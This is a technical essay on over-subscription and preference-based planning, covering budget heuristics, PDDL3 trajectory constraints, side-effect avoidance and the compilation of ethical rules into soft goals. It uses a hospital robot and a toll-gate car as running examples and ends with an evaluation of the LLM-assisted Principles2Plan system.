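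A small example in Katz and Keyder (2022), *A∗ Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning*, suggests one reason. An agent starts at the first of three places in a row. Visiting each of the other two is worth 10, and each move costs 1. A heuristic that ignores the budget predicts that the agent will lose nothing, because it can eventually visit both. But with a budget of 1 the agent must give up 10 points, and with a budget of 0 it must give up 20. In many standard problems, the agent can get from any situation to any other if cost is ignored, so this kind of heuristic doesn't help the planner.

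Katz and Keyder therefore designed heuristics that account for the remaining budget. One ignores every action that cannot be reached within that budget. They combined these heuristics with A*, the standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost paths, which extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost. A* normally saves time by discarding a higher-cost route to a state it has already reached. Here each route has two costs, lost value and budget spent. A* can therefore discard a route only if the earlier one is at least as good on both, because a route that has lost more value may have more budget left.

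Their best heuristic solved 778 problems at the 75 per cent budget and 701 at the full budget, compared with 748 and 651 for blind branch-and-bound search. At the 25 per cent budget, blind search solved slightly more, because a small budget leaves so few states that a planner can search them all.

Speck and Katz (2021) used symbolic search, which processes whole sets of states at once, and found that it competed well with heuristic search. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) also focuses on the budgeted problem, on the grounds that net-benefit planning already has a simple compilation and that researchers consider over-subscription planning harder.

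### How hard the problem is

In general, over-subscription planning is PSPACE-complete, like net-benefit planning, but the two differ in difficulty on some simpler problems. Katz and Mirkis considered the case in which every fact is true or false and no fact affects any other. A net-benefit planner can then evaluate each goal separately. It delivers the medicine because 8 is more than 6, and skips the question because 3 is less than 4. With a budget, all the goals draw on the same minutes, so the planner has to compare combinations of goals. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. It is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

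Katz and Mirkis call their case *weakly* NP-complete because the difficulty comes from large numbers. A planner can work through every possible budget from 0 up to the limit, which is practical when the limit is 10 minutes but not when it is a number with fifty digits. A modeller can therefore make such a problem easier by measuring time in minutes instead of milliseconds, at some loss of accuracy.

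*On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) identifies a case in which the order of difficulty is reversed. It treats both problems as optimisation tasks with budgets of moderate size. If all goals have the same weight and all actions the same cost, over-subscription planning falls into an easier class, while net-benefit planning stays as hard as before. Equal weights reduce a plan's value to the number of goals it achieves, so the hospital robot would have to value a courtesy as much as a dose of medicine.

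Planners that do not have to find the best plan still face Smith's difficulty. *Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning* (Olaya and Riddle, 2025) describes a leading method that estimates the cost of each goal from a simplified plan, then focuses on the goals that seem to fit the budget. The simplified plans often underestimate the real cost, so the planner selects too many goals. Estimating costs from real plans gave better first plans, but the advantage shrank when the planner had more time to improve its result.

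A budget can also shrink after a plan has been approved, which is the case studied in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026). Spacecraft operators, for example, may prefer to leave out parts of a command sequence that has passed its safety checks, because a new sequence would need checking again. The planner may only keep or skip each step of the old plan, without changing the order. Even this restricted problem is NP-complete. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya solved it with an over-subscription planner and, with better results, with integer linear programming, which expresses the choices as equations and inequalities over whole numbers.

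The method removes the steps that support the least valuable goals, so it is likely to drop ethical goals with low weights. If a hospital approved the robot's ten-minute plan and then cut the budget to nine minutes, the reduced plan would deliver the medicine without asking permission to enter the room. The hospital might have approved the original plan only because the robot asked first. If the modeller made permission a precondition of entering the room, the planner could not remove the request and still deliver the medicine.

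### What the budget leaves open

With a budget, the modeller no longer has to weigh value against cost, but still has to weigh values against each other. Suppose the robot can also fetch a newspaper, which has a weight of 4 and takes 4 minutes. With 10 minutes, medicine and the newspaper together are worth 12, and medicine and courtesy are worth 11, so the robot fetches the newspaper and enters without asking. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change this result, but raising the weight of courtesy from 3 to 5 would reverse it. The result therefore depends on how the modeller compares courtesy with newspapers, and some philosophers doubt that all values can share a scale. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) keeps the budget but drops the weights, on the assumption that users' preferences are hard to elicit and do not fit into a utility function.

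An engineer can measure a physical budget such as battery charge, but somebody usually has to decide how many minutes a robot may spend on one patient. Raising that limit from 9 to 10 minutes makes the robot ask, and its working time rises from 6 minutes to 10. An administrator who raises the limit for this reason has judged that the courtesy is worth 4 minutes. With a net-benefit planner, the modeller would have had to make the same comparison.

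The administrator's limit also gives less stable results than an exchange rate. With a limit of 12 minutes and one patient, the robot asks and delivers the medicine. If a second patient needs the same medicine, and that delivery has the same weight and takes as long, the robot spends all 12 minutes on the two deliveries and asks nobody. A net-benefit planner with a rate of 0.5 points per minute would ask in both cases, because asking would add 3 points and the time it takes would subtract 2. Under the budget, the robot becomes less courteous when the ward is busy, although nobody has changed the weight of courtesy or the limit.

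## Rules about the course of a plan

A soft goal concerns only the last state of a plan. Suppose the hospital robot carries medicine on a trolley, and the modeller gives a weight of 5 to the soft goal "the fire exit is clear". The robot can leave the trolley in front of the exit, deliver the medicine and then take the trolley away. The exit is clear at the end, so the plan earns all 5 points. No fire can break out in the static world of a classical model, so the score does not reflect the danger of blocking the exit.

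A rule that a robot should ask before entering a patient's room raises a similar problem. If the soft goal is the fact "asked", the robot can satisfy it by asking permission after it has entered and delivered the medicine.

One remedy is a memory fact, which some action can make true but no action can make false again. "Lied" in the hospital dilemma of Jedwabny and colleagues is such a fact. For the robot, the modeller could have the action of entering make "entered uninvited" true if the robot has not asked. An ordinary soft goal can then reward plans in which this fact stays false. But the modeller has to change every action that could break the rule. If the robot can also reach the room through a shared bathroom and the modeller overlooks that door, a plan can send the robot in uninvited that way and still satisfy the soft goal.

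The other remedy is a trajectory constraint, a condition on the states the plan passes through. The modeller writes the rule once, and a program works out how the actions affect it.

### Preferences in PDDL3

*Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) added trajectory constraints to the standard planning language for the 2006 International Planning Competition. Four of the new operators can express many simple rules.

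| Constraint | What the plan must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state, including the first and the last | the fire exit is always clear |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | the robot is at the nurses' desk at some point |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken run of states | the robot is in the patient's room at most once |
| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in some earlier state | the robot has asked before it is in the room |

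Such a constraint is hard unless the modeller labels it a preference. Gerevini and Long suggest putting hard constraints in the domain file when they express safety conditions, laws or operating procedures that every plan must respect. A preference affects only the metric, the formula that the planner minimises or maximises. The rule about asking could look like this, with a penalty of 3:

```
(:constraints
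  (preference ask-first
    (sometime-before (in-room) (asked))))
(:metric minimize
  (* 3 (is-violated ask-first)))
```

The expression "is-violated" stands for the number of preferences with the given name that the plan fails to satisfy. Here is the rude plan, state by state:

| State | Action just taken | In the room | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | no |
| 1 | enter | yes | no |
| 2 | deliver | yes | no |
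| 3 | ask | yes | yes |
| 4 | leave | no | yes |

The robot is in the room in state 1, and "asked" is false in state 0, the only earlier state. The plan therefore violates the preference and incurs the penalty of 3, whatever the robot does afterwards. If the robot asks first, "asked" is true in state 1 and the robot is in the room in state 2, so the penalty is 0. A soft goal on the last state could not distinguish the two plans, because "asked" is true at the end of both.

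The rule still lets one question cover all later visits, so a robot that asks on Monday could come and go all week. A modeller who wants a new question for each visit can make the robot lose its permission whenever it leaves, and require it to have permission whenever it is in the room. Gerevini and Long use the same pattern for a person who never wants to be at a restaurant without a reservation.

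They kept the language simple for the competition. Constraints can refer to states but not to actions, and one temporal operator cannot contain another. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, later studied constraints on actions.

Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, had already proposed a richer language without either restriction. It can express a wish never to drive while it is snowing, and it lets users grade alternatives from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). In their example Claire, who is tired and hungry, rates spaghetti at 0, pizza at 0.4 and crêpes at 0.5. For effort, she rates a takeaway at 0, cooking without leaving home at 0.2, a restaurant at 0.7 and cooking after a trip to the shop at 0.9.

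The modeller chooses how to combine the two preferences, and this choice can change which plan ranks first. If food takes priority and effort only breaks ties, spaghetti at a restaurant is the best of four plans and a takeaway pizza is third. If the planner adds the grades instead, the pizza ranks first. The grades can also be words such as "good" and "bad". *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) likewise allows an agent to use some of its values only as tiebreakers.

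### Tracking a rule with an automaton

*Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning* (Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2018) extends Keyder and Geffner's compilation to rules about the course of a plan. It translates each rule into a finite automaton, a device that reads the plan's states one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of positions.

The automaton for the rule about asking needs three positions, "waiting", "asked" and "broken". It starts at "waiting". If it reads a state in which the robot is in the room, it moves to "broken". If it reads a state in which the robot has asked and is still outside, it moves to "asked". Once it reaches "broken" or "asked", it stays there. The plan satisfies the rule if the automaton finishes at "waiting" or "asked".

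The compiled problem has an extra variable that records the automaton's position. Every action has added conditional effects, which occur only when their conditions hold, that update this variable. These effects depend on the state before the action, so the variable is always one step behind, and an extra action at the end brings it up to date. In the rude plan, entering the room leaves the variable at "waiting", and the delivery moves it to "broken". A last action, "penalize", then adds the weight of each broken rule as a penalty, which is 3 here.

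Wright and colleagues proved that an optimal plan for the compiled problem is also optimal for the original. The cost of the "penalize" action depends on the state, which many planners cannot handle, but an existing method can split the action into several with fixed costs. These are essentially Keyder and Geffner's end, collect and forgo actions.

The size and number of the automata are a larger problem. In the worst case, the size of an automaton is doubly exponential in the length of its rule, growing like 2^(2^n) for a rule of length n. The rule about asking is far from this worst case, but each instance of a rule gets its own automaton. A ward with 50 patients would need 50 extra variables, and every action would need effects to update them.

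Wright and colleagues tested the method on competition problems and on easier versions with fewer rules. With the best of three heuristics, the planner found a provably optimal plan for 10 to 39 per cent of the problems, depending on the group. They then ran the planner with all penalties set to zero to see how many rules it would satisfy by accident. In one group of storage problems, the plans satisfied 99.9 per cent of the rules when the penalties were on and 48.4 per cent when they were off. If a few test plans follow a rule, that is therefore only weak evidence that the rule influences the planner.

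One group had no hard goals, and its original penalties were so low that the best plan was to do nothing and break the rules. Wright and colleagues multiplied those penalties by ten, and some plans still satisfied none of the rules.

Because "penalize" comes last, the cost of a partial plan does not show which rules it has broken so far. Wright and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which adds a rule's weight to the cost when its automaton enters a bad position and subtracts it when the automaton leaves. This also preserves the best plan, but it requires negative costs, which most heuristics do not support. Raising the costs to avoid negative numbers adds a further cost for every step spent in a bad position, which can change the best plan.

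Suppose the robot should visit the nurses' desk at some point, with a penalty of 3 if it never does, and its actions add no penalty of their own. A three-step plan that reaches the desk on its last step should rank above a one-step plan that never goes there. If the planner instead applies the penalty after each step that leaves the visit undone, the longer plan's total is 6 and the shorter plan's is 3. Wright and colleagues report that this version favours the shortest plan, or the empty plan if there are no hard goals.

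Percassi and Gerevini showed in 2019 that the automata are unnecessary for the main PDDL3 operators. Their compiler adds at most two facts for each preference. For an "always" rule, it adds a fact that records a violation and changes only the actions that could cause one. This is the memory fact of the first remedy, but a program now finds the actions to change, as with the bathroom door. With a blind search, the planner solved 57 per cent of the storage problems, compared with about 25 per cent in Wright and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of problems were sampled separately, so the comparison is rough, but Percassi and Gerevini used a slower computer and half the time limit.

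A modeller who wants no exceptions can make the constraint hard. In *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021) compile hard constraints away without using automata. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study conditions that must stay false throughout the plan. They find that planners often do better without compilation if they learn during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition.

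### Charging once or every time

Violating an "always" preference is penalised only once per plan, like missing a soft goal, whereas an action cost applies every time the action is performed. This difference can determine whether a robot follows a rule at all.

Suppose the robot has to leave its trolley somewhere during each delivery. Leaving it at the fire exit has no extra cost, while leaving it in an alcove further away costs 2. The modeller can discourage blocking the exit with a penalty of 5 for breaking the rule "the exit is always clear", or with a cost of 5 for parking there.

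| Deliveries | Alcove every time | Exit every time, "always" preference | Exit every time, action cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

The robot always uses the alcove with the action cost. With the preference, it still does so on a day with one or two deliveries, but on a day with three it blocks the exit every time. A plan that blocks the exit only once that day has a cost of 9, because the robot incurs the full penalty and still walks to the alcove twice. After the first violation, the rule adds no further penalty for blocking the exit again.

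A single penalty makes sense for some values. Telling a visitor a patient's diagnosis a second time may do no further harm. But if the robot tells three visitors, the modeller probably wants to count three breaches. The modeller can do this in PDDL3 by changing where "for all" appears. In Gerevini and Long's example, a group of tourists should visit Paris. A single preference that all of them visit is violated once, however many miss it, while separate preferences for each tourist give one violation for each person who misses it. Similarly, with a separate preference for each patient, there would be one violation for each patient whose room the robot entered without asking, but still only one if the robot entered that patient's room every hour.

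Bienvenu and colleagues point out another difficulty with such counts. A meal with two frozen ingredients out of seven violates "use fresh ingredients" more times than a meal whose only ingredient is frozen, and PDDL3 cannot divide the count by the number of ingredients. Similarly, a robot that serves 40 patients could look worse than one that serves two, even if it treats each patient better.

Neither kind of penalty depends on how long a violation lasts. With the action cost, a robot that blocks the exit all day incurs a penalty of 5, and one that blocks it three times for a minute each incurs 15. Gerevini and Long mention the length of a violation as a possible extension, but their 2005 language does not include it.

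### Ways around a penalty

An action cost can miss other ways of causing the same harm, a problem that the "always" preference avoids. If the modeller penalises only the action "park at the exit", a robot that can also unload boxes there can block the exit with them without penalty. A planner that minimises cost will use the boxes whenever that gives the lowest total cost, because the model doesn't represent the two actions as equally dangerous.

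In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, an action with only bad effects need not count as bad, so the modeller must give similar actions similar values. A rule about the exit being blocked covers the trolley, the boxes and any other obstacle in the model.

Rules about states can have gaps too. One of Gerevini and Long's examples requires a taxi to be clean at some point after it has been used and is at the depot, but they note that a taxi that never returns to the depot does not need cleaning. If cleaning has a cost and no goal requires the taxi to return, the lowest-cost plan may leave it dirty in the street. Similarly, the robot can obey the rule that it should be in the patient's room at most once by staying there all day, because "at-most-once" counts unbroken periods.

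### Harms that no rule mentions

A modeller cannot write a rule for every possible harm. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being.

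They proposed two general constraints. The first, "dont-disturb", requires that if a given condition is true of an object at the start, it stays true of that object after every action. Unlike "always", it can be satisfied even when something is already wrong. If one of a user's private files is readable at the start, no plan can satisfy a rule that all the files are always private, but "dont-disturb" only requires the agent to avoid exposing any more of them. As a result, "dont-disturb" constraints can never contradict one another.

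Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares its effects with every protected condition. If there is a conflict, it has four possible responses:

- **Disavow:** accept the action if the harmful effect was already true at the start.
- **Confront:** if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, make sure that they do not arise. A robot whose wheels leave marks only when dirty could clean them first.
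- **Evade:** make another part of the condition true, so that the effect does no damage.
- **Refuse:** leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the protected condition is that every file either exists on the disk or has a copy on tape, and a step in the plan would delete a file that has no copy. The planner cannot disavow the deletion, because the file exists at the start, or confront it, because the deletion is unconditional. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise, it must refuse to delete the file.

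The second constraint, "restore", applies only to the plan's final state. The agent may open drawers or decompress files as long as it leaves them as it found them. Checking the final state is enough here because opening a drawer temporarily harms nobody. Weld and Etzioni rank "dont-disturb" above the user's goal and "restore" below it, so the agent refuses an order that would destroy a protected file but will leave a drawer open if the order requires it.

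Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if the planner has already chosen the one of two ways to reach the goal that makes a mess that can't be cleaned up. They did not encounter this problem in the cases they studied, where most actions were reversible. They left open how to limit the use of resources that an agent may legitimately consume, such as the eggs in an omelette. A user still has to specify which conditions to protect, and may overlook some, such as the one that would rule out the oil slick.

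Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, reduce this burden by starting from the whole state. They define a side effect as any change that the goal did not ask for, and distinguish three kinds:

- A *fluent side effect* is a fact that differs between the first state and the last, although the goal did not require the change.
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but cannot do so afterwards.
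- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's particular way of achieving a goal no longer works, even if there is another way.

In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and one plan that includes cleaning leaves only one goal out of reach. That plan has two policy side effects, because the raccoon also has to take a different route to the fountain.

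To minimise fluent side effects, Klassen and colleagues turn each initial fact that the goal does not mention into a soft goal and use Keyder and Geffner's compilation. Goal side effects need a more elaborate compilation. When the truck has reached the factory, the planner saves a copy of the state. It then tries to get the beaver to the tree using only the beaver's actions, restores the saved state and repeats the search for the next goal. It incurs a penalty for each goal it gives up, so the optimal plan is the one in which the truck leaves the most valuable set of goals within reach.

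They compared these methods with ordinary planning on 12 problems. Minimising goal side effects reduced their total from 10 to 1, and minimising policy side effects reduced theirs from 46 to 17. Minimising the number of changed facts was less reliable. In the truck problem, it reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals. In one floor-painting problem, it reduced them from 6 to 2 but made another agent's goal unreachable, which the ordinary plan had not done. A small change can do more damage than several large ones, so the number of changed facts is a poor measure of harm.

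Planning to avoid side effects also takes longer. It took between about 5 and 164 seconds per problem, not counting compilation, while ordinary planning took at most half a second. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in one storage problem without changing the task, compilation time rose from about 1 second to about 50.

All three definitions apply only to the state at the end of the plan. If the truck blocks the raccoon's path and then cleans it, the obstruction does not count, just as the trolley at the fire exit does not. This fits the model, in which the animals wait until the truck has finished, but real animals and patients move while a robot is working. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also warn that a robot might protect the goals on its list by disrupting unlisted ones.

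Using the initial state as the baseline also depends on the assumption that only the robot changes the world. In a classical model, the initial state is what would have remained if the robot had done nothing. Outside such a model, other people also make changes, and a robot that tried to keep everything as it was at the start would resist those changes. This is one reason why some definitions of harm compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened.

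Finally, the model must contain the facts that matter, because a planner cannot avoid breaking a vase if no fact records whether the vase is broken. Klassen and colleagues observe that people usually design planning models for one task and leave such facts out. Models learned from data might include many more of them, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may then become an important problem, because the goals would not rule out many of the harmful changes in the models.

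## Ethical rules compiled into soft goals

PDDL has no separate category for ethical preferences. A penalty for blocking a fire exit is written the same way as a penalty for delivering a parcel late, and only the modeller knows that one expresses a moral concern. In *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021), Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, who had already worked together on the hospital dilemma, observed that planning technology offered no simple and direct way to support ethical features. They proposed a framework that would.

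The framework centres on ethical rules, which modellers use to state preferences among "ethically charged features" and to capture various ethical theories. Jedwabny reports that the framework can combine the strengths of these theories and that a classical planning domain with ethical rules can be compiled into soft goals in PDDL.

Zhong and colleagues, whose Principles2Plan system builds on this work, describe ethical features as the positive or negative ethical characteristics of a rule, and give dishonesty as an example of a negative one. The same feature could appear in very different problems, such as a car presenting a false identity or a care robot telling a patient that an injection won't hurt.

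In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) summarise the method as creating a linearization from a ranking over ethical rules. In mathematics, a linearization turns a ranking that leaves some pairs of items uncompared into a single order of all the items. Suppose a hospital ranks honesty and privacy above punctuality but has never compared honesty with privacy. Two linearizations fit this ranking, one with honesty first and one with privacy first. The choice between them matters at the toll gate, where using the false identity is dishonest but keeps the passengers' journey private.

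Kolker and colleagues class the method as qualitative, in contrast to approaches that maximise expected utility. But the PDDL3 metric is a numeric formula, so a planner that uses it to compare soft goals needs a weight for each one, and the ranking has to be converted into these weights before the planner can use it.

### From two mechanisms to one

In the 2020 version of the hospital dilemma, Jedwabny and colleagues used norms for deontology and utilities for consequentialism. The utilities were a compact way to rank every possible set of consequences. Taking the highway (utility 5), lying (−2) and being fined (−6) can be combined in eight ways. From best to worst, these are the highway alone (5), the highway with a lie (3), none of the three (0), the highway with a fine (−1), a lie alone (−2), all three together (−3), a fine alone (−6) and a lie with a fine (−8). Twenty such facts would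 give more than a million combinations, too many to rank by hand.

Jedwabny and colleagues implemented the consequentialist part in answer set programming, a form of logic programming where a solver searches for sets of facts that fit a list of rules. Their program labelled each action as permitted or forbidden according to a chosen ethical theory. It could also add up an action's good and bad effects separately, which is useful for a principle based only on harm. The solver also had to do the planning, over a number of steps that the user set in advance.

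Ethical rules compiled into soft goals don't need a special solver, because any planner that supports soft goals can solve the compiled problem. With the collect-and-forgo compilation, planners that handle only action costs can solve it too. Soft goals can also express more than one ethical theory, because they can reward the absence of an act as well as a good consequence.

Virtue ethics is harder to fit into this form. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), explains that it asks what a person with virtues such as courage or temperance would do. A planning model contains no such person, so the modeller would first have to decide how a courageous rescue robot behaves, perhaps that it enters a burning building when somebody is inside, and could then reward that behaviour. The planner would be following the modeller's idea of courage in this one situation.

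The survey also mentions particularists, who treat every ethical theory as a rule of thumb and want to judge each case separately. A particularist could accept that dishonesty counts against the car at the toll gate but deny that it counts against a robot hiding a surprise party from a patient. A modeller can handle one such exception by adding a condition to the rule, but a particularist would not expect the list of conditions ever to be complete.

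### A rule with an exception

Zhong and colleagues' point about urgent medical need and the unauthorised shortcut could also apply to lying. Suppose the modeller decides that presenting a false identity is dishonest unless a passenger needs urgent care. In ordinary PDDL, the action of presenting identity B can have a conditional effect that makes the fact "dishonest" true only if "emergency" is false. A soft goal then rewards plans in which "dishonest" is still false at the end.

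Let the weights be 5 for the highway, 6 for having no fine and 6 for not being dishonest, with no action costs.

| Plan | Leisure trip | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, false identity | 11 | 17 |
| Side road | 12 | 12 |
| Highway, own identity | 11 | 11 |

The weights are the same in both columns, but the car takes the side road on a leisure trip and lies in an emergency. Its choice changes because the condition determines whether the lie counts as dishonest.

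Another modeller might think that a lie in an emergency is still dishonest, but that speed then matters more. They would drop the exception and raise the weight of the highway in an emergency, say from 5 to 10. Both highway plans would then score 16 and the side road 12, so the car could just as well present its own identity and pay the fine. Both modellers allow the car to lie to save a life, but they disagree about whether the lie is still a wrong that the car should avoid if it can. Their answer affects how the planner ranks the two highway plans.

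Conditions like these can refer only to what the planner can predict. Kolker and colleagues object that Jedwabny's approach, like several others, assumes determinism. This assumption matters in their main example, where the outcomes are uncertain. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without her permission. In the simple version of the problem, if Hal steals the insulin, the probability that both survive is 0.6, that only Hal dies 0.15, that only Carla dies 0.15, and that both die 0.1. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, his chance of survival is 0.16.

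A classical planner needs a single outcome for each action. If the modeller picks the most likely one, stealing leaves both people alive, and theft is the only ethically relevant feature of the plan. The model omits Carla's one-in-four chance of dying, so a rule against endangering others cannot apply. The modeller could add a fact such as "Carla is at risk" by hand, but a risk of 1 per cent would then count the same as a risk of 25 per cent unless the modeller wrote separate facts for different levels of risk.

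### PDDL-Ethical and the drafting of rules

Zhong and colleagues use two tools from Jedwabny's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Montpellier, which dblp's *Martin Jedwabny* page lists as *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning*. One is PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for ethical constructs, and the other is a method for translating it into ordinary PDDL with action costs.

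The 2021 paper compiled ethical rules into soft goals. This differs from putting a cost on the action of lying when a plan contains several lies, because the cost applies to each lie but a missed soft goal counts only once.

Both tools assume somebody has already written the rules, which takes a lot of work because a rule for one ward or one toll road may be of little use elsewhere. In their survey, Zhong and colleagues distinguish general rules, such as Kant's principle of treating people as ends and not merely as means, from domain-specific rules, such as traffic laws. General rules apply widely but do not specify which action a planner should avoid in a particular problem.

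*Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026), by Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, uses a language model for this step. Its pipeline, which Principles2Plan later adopted, turns high-level principles into rules for a specific problem, then turns those rules into action costs. On its research page, *Machine Ethics*, the group says that, to its knowledge, this is the first attempt to automate the writing of ethical rules for planners.

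Principles2Plan gives the pipeline its first user interface, in which users work through four pages. Zhong and colleagues published it in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

On the first page, the user uploads the domain and problem files, describes the initial state, states any assumptions about the problem, names the principles and chooses a language model. The assumptions may matter a great deal, since "the passenger is having a heart attack" should lead to different rules from "the passenger is going to the beach". People who only want to try the system can load ready-made examples about autonomous vehicles, care for the elderly, or firefighting and rescue.

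The language model then drafts rules in ordinary language, using a fixed structure that includes ethical features. The second page shows these rules and the model's explanation of why it generated each one from the problem and the principles. The user can change, delete or add rules, and then gives each ethical feature a significance from 1 to 5. The page marks which features are positive and which are negative.

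Next, the language model turns the edited rules into PDDL-Ethical code. The third page displays the rules and the code side by side so that the user can check that they match. A program then applies the method from Jedwabny's thesis and passes the resulting PDDL file, with its action costs, to Fast Downward. The fourth page shows the new plan next to the plan for the original problem.

The system therefore uses two kinds of translation, one by a language model and one by the fixed procedure from the thesis. The language model may misread a principle or write code that does not match a rule, and it can make a different mistake each time. The fixed procedure gives predictable results once the code is right. The user's review of the code is the last check before that procedure starts.

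That review requires some knowledge of PDDL and PDDL-Ethical. Zhong and colleagues want to reach experts in ethically sensitive fields, as well as researchers in robotics and AI ethics, but recognise that these users are unlikely to have that knowledge. A nurse could easily see that a rule about entering patients' rooms is wrong for a particular ward, but might still approve code that attaches the rule to the wrong action. Zhong and colleagues leave reducing this requirement to future work and report no test of how many errors users catch.

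Zhong and colleagues compare their pipeline with the work of Favier and colleagues (2025), who chose a different target language. Favier's system uses language models to break down constraints in ordinary language and write them in PDDL3. It already had an interface, but the interface was for general constraints and did not start from ethical principles.

### What the test results measure

Zhong, Song and Pagnucco tested the pipeline on nine ethical planning scenarios in three domains, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as the language model. *Machine Ethics* reports that the generated rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82 and that code generation succeeded in 82.2 per cent of cases "with minimal manual edits". Zhong and colleagues call the results promising but not exceptional, and expect that the prototype may need more human intervention in its current form.

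Sentence-BERT is a program that converts a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A value of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. This test presumably compared the model's rules with rules that people had written for the same scenarios.

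A score like this shows that the model's rules cover roughly the right topics, but it is weaker evidence that they give the right instructions. "The car should lie about its identity to avoid a fine" and "The car should not lie about its identity to avoid a fine" differ only by the word "not", so a measure of general similarity may put them close together. "Show the toll operator your real number plate" has almost the same practical meaning as the second sentence but shares few words with it. All the rules for one scenario also mention the same people, places and objects, which probably raises the score of even a poor rule. The 0.82 would be easier to interpret next to the score of some deliberately bad rules.

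The reference rules also limit the evaluation. If their author had overlooked privacy, a model that also left it out could score high, and one that included it might score lower.

The second result is that code generation succeeded in 82.2 per cent of cases. The test must have included several cases for each of the nine scenarios, because seven successes out of nine would be 77.8 per cent and eight would be 88.9. The reported rate would fit 37 successes in 45 cases. Even with small corrections by a person allowed, code generation failed in more than one case in six. The rate without corrections would be more relevant to somebody who cannot read PDDL-Ethical. Newer language models would probably do better at generating the code.

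Neither result measures whether the plans were ethical. Suppose the user approves the rule "the car should not present a false identity", but the language model attaches the penalty to presenting the car's true identity, A, instead of the false one, B. The code is valid and Fast Downward can find a plan, but the code penalises the car for being honest. Even if the code matched the rule, the car might still lie if the penalty were too low.

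In their survey, Zhong and colleagues list ethical performance as a separate criterion from computational efficiency and divide it into normative and descriptive performance. Normative ethics develops theories of how people should behave, while descriptive ethics studies how they behave and judge. Researchers could test descriptive performance on the nine scenarios by showing people unlabelled plans made with and without the generated rules and asking which plan they found more acceptable.

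A normative test would check the plans against an ethical theory. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, another paper on the *Machine Ethics* page, expresses several principles from moral philosophy in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions and their results. It uses these principles to verify whether a plan is permissible, but the tester would still have to choose which principle to apply.

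### Choosing features, conditions and numbers

All the moral judgments in this process come from people and a language model before the Fast Downward planner starts. These judgments determine which features count, when they count and how much.

The choice of principles alone can reverse a result. Suppose the user in the toll example enters privacy instead of honesty. The language model might then draft a rule against revealing the passengers' identity, and the modeller might give it the same weight of 6 that the rule against dishonesty had. On a leisure trip, the plan with the false identity would score 17, the side road 12 and the honest highway plan 5, so the car would lie, and an ethical rule would favour the lie. If the user entered both principles, with a weight of 6 each, the side road would beat the false identity plan by 18 to 17.

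In Principles2Plan, the language model makes the first proposal, so it influences this choice even though the user makes the final decision. Missing rules are harder for users to notice and correct than bad ones. For example, a user who asked only for privacy would get sensible privacy rules, each with an explanation, and might never think about honesty.

Small differences in a rule's conditions can change a plan too. Kolker and colleagues found this in a longer version of the insulin problem, in which Hal can leave money for Carla. A large sum has a 70 per cent chance of covering the cost of the insulin, and a small sum 10 per cent. When the moral theories in the model concerned only the two people's lives, it made no difference how much Hal left. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, with the same priority as the two lives, did not stop the theft. Replacing that rule with one that allowed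 stealing with compensation led Hal to leave the larger sum.

Zhong and colleagues list who should make such decisions among five questions that shape the field. Some systems in their survey take their rules from professional codes or legal texts, while others learn from expert judgments or public surveys. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system before anyone uses it, including owners, regulators and the people it affects. These groups may well disagree. For example, the owner of a toll road would probably give more weight to honesty at the gate than the passengers would.

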